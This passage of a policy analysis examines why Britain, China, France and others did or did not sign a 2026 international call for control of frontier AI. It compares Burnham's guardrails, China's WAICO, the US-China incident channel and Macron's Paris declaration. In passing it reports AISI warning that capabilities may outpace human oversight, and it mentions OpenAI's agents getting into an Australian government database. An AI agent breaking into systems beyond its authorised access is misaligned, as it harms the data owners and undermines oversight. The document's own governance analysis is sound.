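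Jones knew all this and still wanted to sign. Canada and Australia also depend heavily on American goodwill, and both signed. The companies were unlikely to punish Britain for endorsing independent evaluation, since Amodei and Altman went to the Security Council that same week to ask for common standards. None of the press accounts mentions a request from Washington that Britain stay away. Burnham's speech was also an odd choice if his main concern was to avoid offending Trump, although Trump could probably overlook a promise about 2027 more easily than a signature on a document that proposes an institution.

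Reluctance to legislate at home is the best-supported explanation, but most of the evidence dates from December, after the call. *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (Business Quarter, 2026) reports that the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, told the BBC on 6 December that he opposed a law requiring independent tests of advanced models. He argued that frontier development is concentrated in the United States and China, and that Britain could lose access to technology developed abroad if it regulated alone. *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’* (Constantin, 2026) describes the risk more specifically, saying that a British law could cut the country off from the newest models.

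In September the government's position was less settled. The Foreign Office told Lord Goldsmith that the government preferred to let existing regulators deal with AI at the point of use. A medical regulator, for instance, looks at an AI product for hospitals, but nobody regulates the underlying model. Yet PA reported that British officials were also threatening to legislate if developers did not give the government full visibility of new models, and Narayan's letter ruled out no options. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) described a government that was struggling in early October to agree how far the rules should go. Undecided ministers had some reason to avoid the word "mandatory". Byrne's committee had just summoned the big AI companies to a hearing on 13 October, where MPs would consider whether the law should require independent tests before deployment.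 If Burnham had signed the call, ministers would have found it harder to reject such a requirement.

However, Reynolds's argument is a poor reason for refusing the call, because he objected to Britain acting alone. If a company can respond to a British law by withholding its models from Britain, the usual remedy is for many countries to adopt the same requirement, so that the company would have to give up all their markets at once. The signatories proposed something close to that. The call also leaves each government free to decide whether to legislate.

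The G20 plan is the best supported of these explanations for Britain's decision not to sign in September, because Burnham himself connected it with Norway's initiative. The meeting with Trump probably made that Monday an especially bad day to sign. London may also have run out of time, since the text was circulated within a week and British departments tend to move slowly. But a lack of time could explain only why Britain hadn't signed on the first day, because the leaders left the call open for later endorsement.

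### AISI's letter and the Liaison Committee

British policy became more urgent during the autumn, at least in tone. On 12 October Narayan told the House of Commons that the government "cannot rely solely on the companies" to assess the risks of their own products (Narayan 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*). He said more than 100 technical specialists at AISI were testing the most advanced systems, and he promised a specialist team to respond to major incidents involving AI agents. In the last week of November a cyberattack forced the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays state benefits, to take some services offline. Burnham later said the attack's speed and nature suggested the attackers had used AI tools.

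AISI wrote to Burnham on 29 November. He published the letter the next day and read two passages of it to the Liaison Committee, the group of senior MPs who question the prime minister on his policies. Byrne (2026) posted a transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*. In the first passage, the institute wrote that AI companies "are now using AI to build their next models" and that there is evidence this is speeding up development. It said it was highly uncertain how far this will go, including whether AI could eventually build more capable AI with no human involvement, a process known as recursive self-improvement.

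In the second passage, AISI concluded that on the current course capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, though it remained "highly uncertain". Elsewhere in the letter, it wrote that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

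The warning resembles the one in the call, but the signatories cited scientists and executives, while Burnham cited a body of his own government that tests the models before their release. That body had named the use of AI to build AI as a mechanism.

Burnham told the committee that he wanted to start "a new conversation about AI". He said the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. He had also spoken to the heads of leading AI companies. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) names Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, and mentions a planned call to Altman. Burnham said some people in the companies had told him governments needed to intervene.

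He then proposed four principles, which Downing Street calls guardrails, as the basis for a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. The plan is for the G20 to sign it at a November 2027 summit, according to ABC News' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026), an AP story. Burnham will host the summit in Manchester (Barker, *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, 2026). The Compact has no published text yet, and Burnham described the guardrails as the start of a conversation.

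More immediately, AISI is to publish details of new international standards "for discussion" before the G20 meets in Miami, where the United States will hand the presidency to Britain. The Foreign Office described both the standards and the meeting as still to come when it answered another parliamentary question on 3 December, published as UK Parliament's *USA* (2026).

### The guardrails beside the call's demands

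Burnham's guardrails and the call cover much of the same ground, but they assign the work differently.

| Subject | Burnham's guardrails | The call |
|---|---|---|
| Human control | People can tell when AI is going wrong and intervene | A general principle of human direction, oversight and control |
| Risks and incidents | Developers tell governments and the public what they know and report incidents quickly | Companies publish safety protocols; governments share reports of serious incidents |
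| Independent checks | Outside experts can check how developers manage risks | Mandatory testing before deployment, and evaluators with sufficient access |
| Public benefit | AI serves science and medicine and stays out of the hands of bad actors | Countries in every region get scientific capacity, expertise and trusted evaluation |
| Standards | AISI drafts them for discussion | Governments develop and coordinate them |
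| Institution | None proposed | UN members explore creating one |

**Human control** is Burnham's first guardrail. His version is more useful than the general principle in the call because someone could in theory test it by checking whether a developer notices when its model misbehaves and can then stop the model. AISI's letter suggests that developers cannot yet show this for the systems they expect to build next, so they may be unable to meet Burnham's standard for now. Neither he nor the signatories have said what should happen to a model that does not meet it.

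On **risks and incidents**, the two proposals would work better together. Burnham's guardrail would require developers to report incidents quickly, which would give governments information to share. He did not say that governments should share these reports with one another, as the call does. At the Liaison Committee, Byrne raised the difficulty of getting companies to be open, noting that Anthropic had recently redacted much of the evidence that an outside evaluator had published about its use of AI. He asked whether the companies would go along with the principles. Burnham's reply that even they were becoming worried about the speed of development was encouraging but did not fully answer the question.

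The wording differs most on **independent checks**. Burnham dropped both "mandatory" and "pre-deployment". He said outside experts should be "able to check" that developers are managing the risks, and Downing Street offered the companies AISI's help with evaluation. The weaker wording was probably deliberate, since Reynolds opposed making testing compulsory by law six days later.

Burnham went further than the signatories in another respect, telling MPs that the experts could potentially be embedded within the AI labs. Tests before deployment catch a dangerous model before it reaches the public, but AISI is worried about AI that companies use internally to build the next model, perhaps months before anyone outside sees the result. An expert working inside the company could notice that use, while an evaluator who receives a finished model shortly before its release could not. Byrne's committee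 also listed controls on internal deployment and training among the things that British law lacks. Downing Street's written version of the guardrails does not include embedding, so the idea may not be included in a draft.

The two texts differ more on **public benefit** than they appear to. The signatories are concerned with fairness between countries, which matters to Kenya and South Africa, while Burnham is concerned with misuse and said developers should focus on how to "concentrate these models in the hands of good actors". These aims can conflict, because the simplest way to keep a model from criminals is to restrict who can have it, and restrictions written in Washington or London can easily shut out a university in Nairobi. Burnham's offer to open AISI's capabilities to other countries partly makes up for this, because it would give them some of the trusted evaluation that the signatories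 ask for.

The call proposes a standing institution, which the Compact so far lacks. Burnham's guardrails include no capability thresholds and no body to watch for them. The G20 cannot easily take on that role, because it has no permanent secretariat and its priorities shift with each new presidency. If the members sign a Compact in Manchester in November 2027, Britain will hand over the chair within weeks, leaving the next host to check whether members have kept their promises.

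Burnham may be leaving out the institution to keep the United States involved. He has not said so, but without an institution the guardrails would be much easier for Trump to accept than the call, especially since the White House Accord already provides for outside auditors.

Britain also has a modest substitute in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which it chairs and whose members include the United States, the EU and France. The Foreign Office described it to Lord Goldsmith as part of Britain's work with other governments on understanding AI. The network could help governments agree on how to measure a model's abilities, but convening heads of government when a model crosses a threshold would be a very different job.

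### Working with Norway without signing

On 12 November, seven weeks after the launch, Narayan signed an agreement on AI with Torgeir Micaelsen, the Norwegian minister who had defended the call on the radio. The Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) does not mention the call, but some of its content resembles the second demand. AISI and its counterpart AI Norway will share good practice in testing and evaluation, and knowledge of the capabilities and risks of advanced systems. The two countries' cybersecurity agencies will also take part.

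The rest is broader and mostly practical. The ministers want to explore cooperation on computing infrastructure, and to bring a British military taskforce together with Norway's Defence Centre for Data and AI to develop and test AI for defence. They also promise to look for ways "UK and Norwegian initiatives" can reinforce cooperation in international forums, and to make AI governance more "interoperable", meaning that rules made in different places should fit together. They don't name the initiatives, but the obvious candidates are Burnham's G20 plan and the call. If so, the two governments had decided to pursue both at the same time.

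Neither the statement nor the call creates legal rights or obligations. Britain was willing to sign a non-binding text on AI safety with Norway, one of the call's two authors, so it is unlikely to have stayed out of the call because it disliked Norway's aims. A stronger clue is that the Norwegian statement includes neither mandatory testing nor a new institution, so a British minister could sign it without taking a position on either.

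The arrangement benefits Norway, which has no frontier developer of its own, by giving it regular contact with a body that tests American models before release. This contact comes from a government that did not sign the call, and most of the governments that did sign have much less to offer.

### Whether Washington and Beijing will agree

The G20 includes both the United States and China, which is the main advantage of Burnham's plan over the call. But it works by consensus, so either country can block or weaken the Compact. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026), published in early December by the London think tank, accepts that the presidency gives Britain a chance to lead on global guardrails but warns that this requires the support of both powers, which Burnham has about a year to win.

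Trump has offered Burnham little basis for an agreement. In September he posted that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", as AP recalled in its story on the Liaison Committee. Burnham seems to have borrowed the word deliberately. He told MPs that the companies were worried about the lack of "guardrails, to use President Trump's phrase", and that his four principles could open a conversation in which everyone was "talking the same language". In doing so, he politely treated Trump's refusal as a starting point for negotiation. The United States also spends less than the United Kingdom on its counterpart to AISI, with an annual budget that AP put at about $10 million, roughly an eighth of AISI's.

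The Foreign Office's answer of 3 December reveals little about how talks with Washington are going. David Reed, a Conservative MP, had asked whether the foreign secretary had discussed with the Americans a proposal to let the US government temporarily halt the development of advanced AI on safety grounds. The minister replied that Britain "engages regularly" with the United States on AI, and that G7 foreign ministers had considered AI safety risks on 9 and 10 November. He did not say whether anyone had raised the proposal.

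Burnham has had more success with the companies. In early December, Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft were among the firms that signed the Dumfries House Principles, ten commitments on responsible development that grew out of a meeting King Charles had hosted in Scotland two months earlier. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, reports that the Ditchley Foundation, a non-profit that works on British–American relations, drafted the text, so the headline slightly overstates the British government's role. Four of those five companies had already signed the White House Accord. The companies' support should help Burnham in Washington, but only governments can sign a G20 agreement.

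Burnham wants other countries to agree that independent experts must be able to check AI developers. His business secretary, Reynolds, made that harder on 6 December by saying that Britain would not act alone in requiring such checks by law. The two positions are consistent if Britain would legislate once others did, which Reynolds's argument about acting alone allows for. But an American or Chinese negotiator can fairly ask why they should bind their companies to checks that Britain has not imposed on Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London.

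If the Compact fails, Britain could still turn to the countries that signed the call. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) argued in October that other middle powers increasingly see the need to cooperate and that Britain should help them do it. Many of those powers were on Støre and Stubb's list. Burnham could join them late and bring AISI with him. He is betting that he can first get something more valuable, an agreement that includes Washington and Beijing. Barker notes that Burnham's first four months as prime minister do not suggest that events will follow his timetable.

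## China: absent from the call, with its own plans for AI governance

China did not sign the call, and its government has given no public reason. Its absence is harder to explain than that of the United States, because Chinese officials have spent three years asking for global governance of AI. In July 2026 they founded an international AI organisation based in Shanghai, and in the week of the call's launch they agreed with Washington on a channel for AI incidents. China already had two projects of its own when Norway and Finland were collecting signatures.

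### What Chinese officials said before and after the launch

Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesperson, talked about AI governance at briefings on 14, 15 and 28 September, about a week before and after the call's launch. None of his published remarks mentions the call. He or a colleague may have commented on it at a Chinese-language briefing that foreign news agencies did not report, but no such comment is known. Any explanation of China's absence is therefore an inference.

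On 14 September Guo responded to Amodei, Altman and Musk, who had called over the weekend for companies to slow frontier development. Their warnings had also prompted Støre to telephone his colleagues. Guo said that fear-mongering, confrontation and "vicious competition" would only hamper sound governance, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026). Amodei had added that a Chinese lead in AI would endanger American national security, which probably explains Guo's tone better than any dislike of caution.

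A day later, when a reporter asked about the same warnings, Guo took a position much closer to Støre's. Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026) quotes him as saying that the speed of AI made it more important to "promptly strengthen safeguards to prevent it from getting out of control". He added that no single country or company could find effective solutions alone. Amodei told the Security Council nearly the same thing eight days later. Guo wanted a framework based on broad consensus, with the UN as the main channel. He also pointed to version 3.0 of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, which Chinese authorities had published the day before with an updated classification of risks.

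On 28 September, a week after the call, Guo repeated that the UN should have the central role and said China was ready to keep talking to the United States, according to Xinhua's *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ* (2026). He called that dialogue an "important pathway" for AI that benefits everyone, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026).

At the UN, China defended global governance while the United States attacked it. The Center on International Cooperation describes the two countries as responding "from opposite positions" at the Security Council meeting of 23 September. China's ambassador contradicted the American position there on the same day that Xi Jinping began a state visit to Washington. Xinhua's round-up of the General Assembly debate on 22 September quotes Guterres and the presidents of the United States, France, Brazil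 and South Korea on AI, but mentions neither the call nor any Chinese speaker. This is consistent with the Chinese government not wanting to take a public position on the call, though a single news agency story is weak evidence.

Chinese leaders and the signatories agree on the general principle of human control. When Xi met Trump again in Shenzhen on 19 November, he said the two countries should make sure that AI "always remains under human control" (Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026)). He had been more specific in a July speech, when he asked for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems "to forestall loss of control". *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes that speech. It is a collection of Chinese statements compiled by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an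 American group that wants international limits on advanced AI and so had a motive to pick encouraging passages.

China has long voiced the same worry about unequal access as the signatories. In June a ministry spokesperson, Mao Ning, said that AI should not belong to the major countries or turn into a contest between them (Xinhua's *AI not owned by major countries, still less dominated by contest* (2026)).

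Guo and Xi differ from the call on who does the checking. They were talking about laws, monitoring and emergency systems that a government can run at home. In the published passages, neither mentions the parts of the call that would require a host state to give something up: testing by people independent of the developer, access for those people, and a way for one state to verify another's promises.

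### From the 2023 initiative to an organisation in Shanghai

Xi Jinping proposed the Global AI Governance Initiative in 2023. Two of its principles shaped what followed, according to *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026), a briefing from SESEC, a European project that follows standardisation in China. One is respect for national sovereignty in the use of AI. The other is that AI should be a global public good, developed under a UN framework so that poorer countries can catch up.

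On 26 July 2025 a conference in Shanghai issued an action plan for global AI governance. The plan describes AI as a possible "international public good" and warns of unprecedented risks alongside the opportunities (Xinhua's *Action Plan on Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025)). At the same conference Premier Li Qiang proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). President Xi Jinping took the proposal to the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit that November, the first time he had presented it to a multilateral meeting of leaders, according to Fudan University.

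For a year after Li's proposal, no country formally announced that it would join, according to The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). On 16 July 2026, 29 states signed WAICO's founding agreement in Shanghai, with Guterres in attendance. The Chinese foreign ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment of the World Artificial* (2026) describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter.

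Eight more states joined soon afterwards. SESEC's early August list has 37 members: 16 in Asia (where it counts Russia), 13 in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean, and three in Europe. They include Indonesia, Pakistan, Brazil, Ethiopia, Vietnam and Iran. A Chinese institute estimates that the members account for nearly half of the world's territory and population. Most have limited technical capability, so China and perhaps Russia would supply much of the expertise.

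Under the agreement a Council of members takes the decisions and a Secretariat carries them out. The Council can admit observers, including states that have not joined, and can set up working groups. WAICO was still settling its leadership in August. SESEC lists three priorities for its work:

- building capacity, meaning that developing countries get training, technology and joint research;
- matching countries that need AI with those that can supply it, partly through open-source projects;
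- supporting the UN, including the Global Digital Compact of 2024.

Xi backed the first of these with a promise of 5,000 training places for developing countries over five years (China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026)).

WAICO's aims also include reducing risks and promoting safe and trustworthy AI. The Council can create working groups at any time, so one on testing is quite possible. But SESEC mentions no power to test a model, inspect a company or check whether a member has kept a promise.

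The institution proposed in the call would focus mainly on standards, verification and meetings when a model crosses a capability threshold instead. The signatories leave it to governments and regional organisations to build capacity in poorer countries. A minister in Lusaka who wants computing power and trained engineers would find WAICO more attractive. WAICO could not yet offer much to a minister worried that an American or Chinese model might break into a government database, and the call's institution does not exist.

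Nothing formally prevents a country from supporting both projects. Kazakhstan, Kenya and South Africa were founding members of WAICO in July and signed the call in September. Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, said in Shanghai that WAICO could become a leading institution in global AI, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Two months later he signed the call, which asks UN members to explore another institution.

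Caixin and Guterres differ on how WAICO fits with China's praise for the UN. According to China Economic Review's summary, the Chinese news outlet Caixin described WAICO as an attempt to shape governance outside the UN system. Guterres called it a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 initiative. Caixin is right that WAICO is legally outside the UN system, because it is a separate body with its own members. Guterres had reasons to be polite to his hosts, but WAICO had also promised to carry out UN agreements at a time when the American government was rejecting UN bodies altogether.

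### Possible reasons for not signing

China may have wanted **a larger part in designing the proposed institution**. Its officials had worked for a year to set up WAICO when Støre and Stubb asked for support for a new institution that two Nordic governments had outlined. The timing and Xi's personal effort on WAICO support this explanation.

But China warmly welcomed the UN's Global Dialogue and scientific panel, which suggests that it does not insist on its own designs. At the Dialogue's launch in September 2025, Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu called their creation "a significant step forward" (Ma (2025), in *Remarks by H.E. Ma Zhaoxu Deputy Minister of Foreign Affairs*). China could also have signed the call and then proposed WAICO as one of the "existing international mechanisms" on which the signatories want to build. Nobody had drafted a charter for the new institution, so an early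 signatory would have had a good chance to influence it.

Another possible reason is that China **dislikes groups formed outside the full UN membership**, and has often objected to them. In December 2024 its ambassador to the UN, Fu Cong, told the Security Council that a small number of countries should not determine how the world governs AI (China Daily's *China's ambassador urges equitable access to bridge North-South divide* (2024)). On 16 November 2026 a reporter asked Mao Ning about an AI supply-chain agreement between the United States and nine other countries. She replied that nobody should draw ideological lines in AI or form closed, exclusive circles (Zeng's *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通* (2026)). China could see the launch list as such a circle, because 12 of the 20 countries are European and several of the others are close American partners.

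The objection applies less to the call, since any government can endorse it. Its signatories include Kenya, South Africa, Kazakhstan and the United Arab Emirates, which makes the group less Western than that of the supply-chain agreement. China also does not apply the principle very strictly to itself. Only 37 of more than 190 states belong to WAICO, China's channel with Washington involves just the two countries, and China has signed earlier AI declarations from summits outside the UN.

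General hostility to the sponsors is unlikely to explain China's absence. Foreign Minister Wang Yi visited Denmark, Sweden, Finland and Norway between 2 and 7 July. China and the four countries agreed to strengthen their dialogue on global AI governance and to explore common rules, according to the Chinese account in Xinhua's *China, Nordic countries agree to strengthen dialogue on global AI governance* (2026). Norway and Finland therefore had a recent, friendly opening to send Beijing the text, but it is not public whether they used it. If Beijing first saw the call in mid-September, it would have had about a week to clear it, just before its president's visit to Washington.

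**Unwillingness to admit outside evaluators** would be a more serious obstacle to signing, but there is little direct evidence for it. The signatories want independent evaluation with "sufficient access". A foreign evaluator inside a Chinese laboratory would learn how good the models are and where they fail. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that some former American officials value even ordinary talks because they give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. Chinese security officials can read such views, which may make them warier of admitting evaluators.

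China also had no obvious domestic body to test frontier models independently, at least in 2025. In June of that year the Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, found that the China AI Safety and Development Association, which represents the country in talks with foreign safety institutes, did not appear to have the structure to do so. Britain could send AISI to do this work, but China would have had to create a testing body, strengthen the association or let in foreign testers.

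However, the call does not say that evaluators must be foreign. A Chinese body independent of the companies would satisfy the wording, and the Chinese government can easily get access to Chinese companies. These companies have also made safety commitments that closely resemble the ones developers made at the 2024 Seoul summit, according to the Carnegie Endowment (January 2025), though only one Chinese firm, Zhipu, had signed the Seoul text itself. Many Chinese developers publish their models' weights, so foreigners can already test those models after release. Testing before release would be a new step, and verification by other states would be a much bigger one. If China objected to anything in the text, it was most likely verification.

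Beijing wants to **catch up with the United States**, which gives it a reason to avoid anything that delays its companies. PolicyCN's *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai* (2026) reports that American export controls on advanced chips and model weights were intensifying by July, and that China regards them as an attempt to preserve American dominance. A developer short of chips cannot easily make up time lost to testing. Amodei's remark about a Chinese lead also gave Chinese officials some reason to suspect the motive behind American appeals for a slowdown.

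But the call does not demand a slowdown. Mandatory tests would delay the leading American developers at least as much as the Chinese developers trying to catch up, and an equal delay usually hurts the leader more. China would also gain if the call led to the wider access to scientific capacity that its signatories want. Export controls give China a strong reason to distrust American proposals, but Norway and Finland wrote this one.

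The weakest of the usual explanations is that **China refuses to be bound while the United States is not**. The call was non-binding, so signing it would have carried little risk for China and would have let Xi appear as the responsible leader on the day before Trump rejected a "globalist scheme". The explanation would make sense for a treaty, because China has no reason to let inspectors into its laboratories if Trump keeps them out of OpenAI. China passed up an easy diplomatic success, which suggests that something in the text or the way it came about bothered Chinese officials, or that nobody asked them in time.

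Xi's state visit may also have discouraged China from signing. He was to meet Trump two days after the launch, with an agreement on AI incidents nearly ready, and may not have wanted to join a public appeal for international control just before. But China's ambassador openly argued for global governance on the day Xi arrived, so fear of annoying Trump cannot have been overwhelming.

Of these explanations, China's wish for a larger part in the design has the most support, because it fits both what China has said and what it has built. It is also the one under which China could most easily sign later. A Chinese government that objected only to the drafting could join once a real negotiation began, while one that objected to verification would join and then try to get verification removed.

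### The talks between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China agreed at a summit in Beijing in May 2026 to begin a new round of talks on AI safety, according to Chow. There was little public sign of the talks until September 16, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States was open to discussing "shared risks" at that weekend's meeting with China (Curi and Caputo (2026), in *U.S. open to discuss AI "shared risks" with China, Bessent says*).

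China and the United States held their first dialogue on AI during the eighth round of their trade negotiations, China's commerce ministry confirmed (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). On 21 September, the day Støre and Stubb published the call, news came of a proposed system for the two countries to alert each other to AI incidents that threaten national security. Bessent wanted more transparency "between the No. 1 and the No. 2 AI powers in the world" (Sedensky, *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*, 2026).

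During the state visit, Xi and Trump established a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with its next meeting in November, and agreed to create a communication channel for incidents (Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026)). The American and Chinese texts, which ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints together, are almost identical, except that the White House wrote "Super Intelligence" while the Chinese State Council wrote "AI". AP's *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (Wu, 2026) reported that the summit produced no major breakthrough and that the Chinese statement had few details, though some experts considered the steps important because working groups can stop problems from escalating.

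In November, Bessent told the National Committee on US–China Relations that the two governments were still setting up the channel, a direct line that would let either promptly warn the other of a serious incident (Sputnik's *美财政部长：美国和中国启动新一轮人工智能对话* (2026)). A week later, the public still did not know who would staff it or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026)).

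Those details matter a great deal, because a channel without agreed definitions could easily go unused in the cases it exists for. If an American company discovered its agents inside a Chinese ministry's database, as OpenAI's agents got into an Australian one, somebody in Washington would have to decide quickly whether this was serious enough to report. The warning would reveal that an American system had broken in, and Chinese officials might suspect espionage and treat the explanation as an excuse.

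Xi and Trump met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, on the sidelines of the APEC summit. Xi asked for closer coordination against AI's security risks. Bessent said afterwards that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), from the news aggregator BigGo Finance, reports that they also agreed on minimum guardrails for AI safety. Xinhua reports Xi as saying only what the two countries "should" do, so it is safer to treat the guardrails as an intention.

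It is unclear whether the November round of the dialogue took place. On 24 November, a Caixin caption to a commentary by Gilad Abiri still described it as scheduled. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump had told the APEC leaders he opposed global regulation of AI. He seems to see no contradiction between that and a private arrangement with Xi, and the two are compatible because a bilateral channel creates no global rules.

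The channel covers one part of the call's second demand, that governments report serious incidents to each other. It is much narrower, because the United States and China have promised nothing to third countries, so Australia, for example, would learn nothing from it. It also applies only after something has gone wrong, whereas a model can cross a capability threshold before it has done any harm. But a prompt, honest report from either host state would be more useful than promises to report from twenty governments that have few incidents to disclose.

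The channel depends on a fragile relationship. New American curbs on AI chips strained that relationship in November (CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026)). Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the leaders left Shenzhen without resolving their disputes over chips and export controls. Because the AI dialogue began inside the trade negotiations, a quarrel over tariffs or chips could interrupt it for reasons unrelated to safety.

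In the commentary *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, Abiri (2026) argues that the two governments should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. The call's first demand is on the same subject. If Washington and Beijing agreed on even a short list of tests, the list would cover most of the world's frontier developers without either government signing the call. Neither has publicly taken up the idea. Trump would have to go beyond the voluntary accord he prefers at home, and Xi would face the question of who checks the Chinese results.

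## France, Japan and India: other absences and later signatures

France, Japan and India also did not sign the call at its launch. On 22 September Stanciuc listed them with the United States, China and the United Kingdom as big AI powers that had not signed. Two days later, reports listed France and Austria as signatories. France is the most useful of these countries for testing explanations of the others' absence, because it has an advanced AI developer, a permanent seat on the Security Council and plans of its own.

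### Endorsements after the launch

On launch day Støre and Stubb urged more leaders to join, as Aas and Revheim-Rafaelsen reported. Few seem to have done so, and the known record is short:

- **21 September:** 22 leaders sign, from 20 countries and the European Commission.
- **By 24 September:** reports name France and Austria as signatories.
- **From then until early December:** no further endorsement has come to light.

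The French and Austrian signatures lack the official confirmation that the first 22 have. The copy posted by the President of Finland dates from 21 September and lists only the launch signatories, so it neither supports nor contradicts the later reports. The French signature is easy to believe because President Macron credited the call by name in a declaration seven weeks afterwards, but the reports are the only evidence for Austria's.

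If both reports are right, 22 countries support the call. Ten are EU members, and one is a permanent member of the Security Council.

As far as is publicly known, the United States, the United Kingdom and China had still not signed the call by early December. An endorsement by any of the three would have been major news, so the lack of a report is fairly good evidence that none of them had signed. It is weaker evidence for small countries, whose leaders could have joined without attracting much attention.

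### What France's signature does to the usual explanations

Macron addressed the General Assembly on 22 September, the same day as Trump and Burnham. According to the Xinhua report in the Global Times, he said a global race to develop frontier models was already under way and France intended to take part. He wanted every region to develop its own computing power, large language models and AI industry, while keeping the ability to scrutinise the systems it uses. He also asked for more international cooperation on AI in particularly sensitive areas, such as space, defence and cybersecurity.

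Much of this fits the call. A government that wants to audit foreign models needs access to them, and the signatories demand access for independent evaluators. But by signing, France went further than Macron had in his speech. The reported parts of the speech don't mention an international institution, and he asked for cooperation only in certain areas, whereas the call covers frontier models in general.

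France, home to Mistral, which develops advanced general-purpose models, signed after launch day. The common explanation for the absences, that AI powers do not sign, is therefore wrong in this simple form. It was already doubtful on launch day, when the leaders of Canada, which has Cohere, and Germany, which has Black Forest Labs, signed.

A narrower version of the explanation is still possible, in which only the countries whose companies build the most capable models stay out. France is a poor test of this version because Mistral's models are not among the world's strongest. Macron more or less conceded this when he said that France intended to join the race. The narrower version fits the United States and China, but it fits Britain badly because Google DeepMind, the leading developer headquartered in London, belongs to an American company.

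France signed even though it wants to compete in AI, which counts against another explanation, that competitors do not sign because testing would slow them down. Like China, France could expect testing to hurt the American leaders most. The EU's AI Act also requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and report serious incidents. Mistral therefore already faced such duties whatever Macron did, and France risked little by asking for similar ones elsewhere.

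However, a government that hopes to catch up has some reason to resist testing rules, because the costs weigh more on small companies than on the large ones that lead the field. Macron evidently did not find this decisive. China is also trying to catch up with the United States, though from much closer behind, and it did not sign. A government's wish to compete is therefore a poor guide to whether it will sign.

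France's example also weakens the idea that a government with its own AI initiative has to stay out of others. France held the G7 presidency, where it was working on AI proposals, and convened the Security Council meeting of 23 September. Burnham's G20 plan competed no more obviously with the call than these efforts did. Britain's position is harder in one respect, though, because Burnham needs the United States and China to consent to a G20 agreement, while Macron could publish a text with whoever was willing.

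### Macron's November declaration

He did so on 9 November, the opening day of the Paris Peace Forum, after bringing together about 50 political leaders, AI executives and researchers, many of them by video. The French presidency published the result as the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), which is separate from the declaration of the February 2025 Paris AI summit. Its signatories name "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models", along with the Security Council meeting and earlier G7 work, among the efforts that had "laid the groundwork for concrete cooperation". This is the clearest official sign so far of the September call's influence.

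The November declaration covers many of the same topics in more detail. Governments, researchers and developers commit to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. They agree to publish their evaluation findings, except sensitive ones, in a standard format and to build a public repository for them. A country with no testing body of its own could then compare results without running the tests. All three groups also want faster warnings of serious incidents, and governments promise secure channels for whistleblowers.

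The declaration is stronger than the call on one subject. In it, developers commit to mechanisms for shutting down models within their control, "including during training and internal use". The call does not demand shutdown mechanisms or checks on internal use.

The declaration is weaker on independent evaluation. Developers promise to support it only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with existing practices, which leaves a reluctant company plenty of room to limit it. The signatories set no capability thresholds and propose no institution, agreeing only to explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help". Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the declaration is too weak, and also points to the absence of shared risk limits.

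Even the wording on verification seems to have been unsettled. The French version and the Dutch government's copy list verification among the subjects on which the participants agreed they urgently needed results. The Canadian copy has the same sentence but omits the word "verification".

The signature lists differ too. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six countries: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands. A note adds that the statement was open to new endorsements and that the list was being updated. A day later, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed the same six plus Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom.

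| Country | The call | The November declaration |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Not signed | Not signed, though a minister took part in the meeting |
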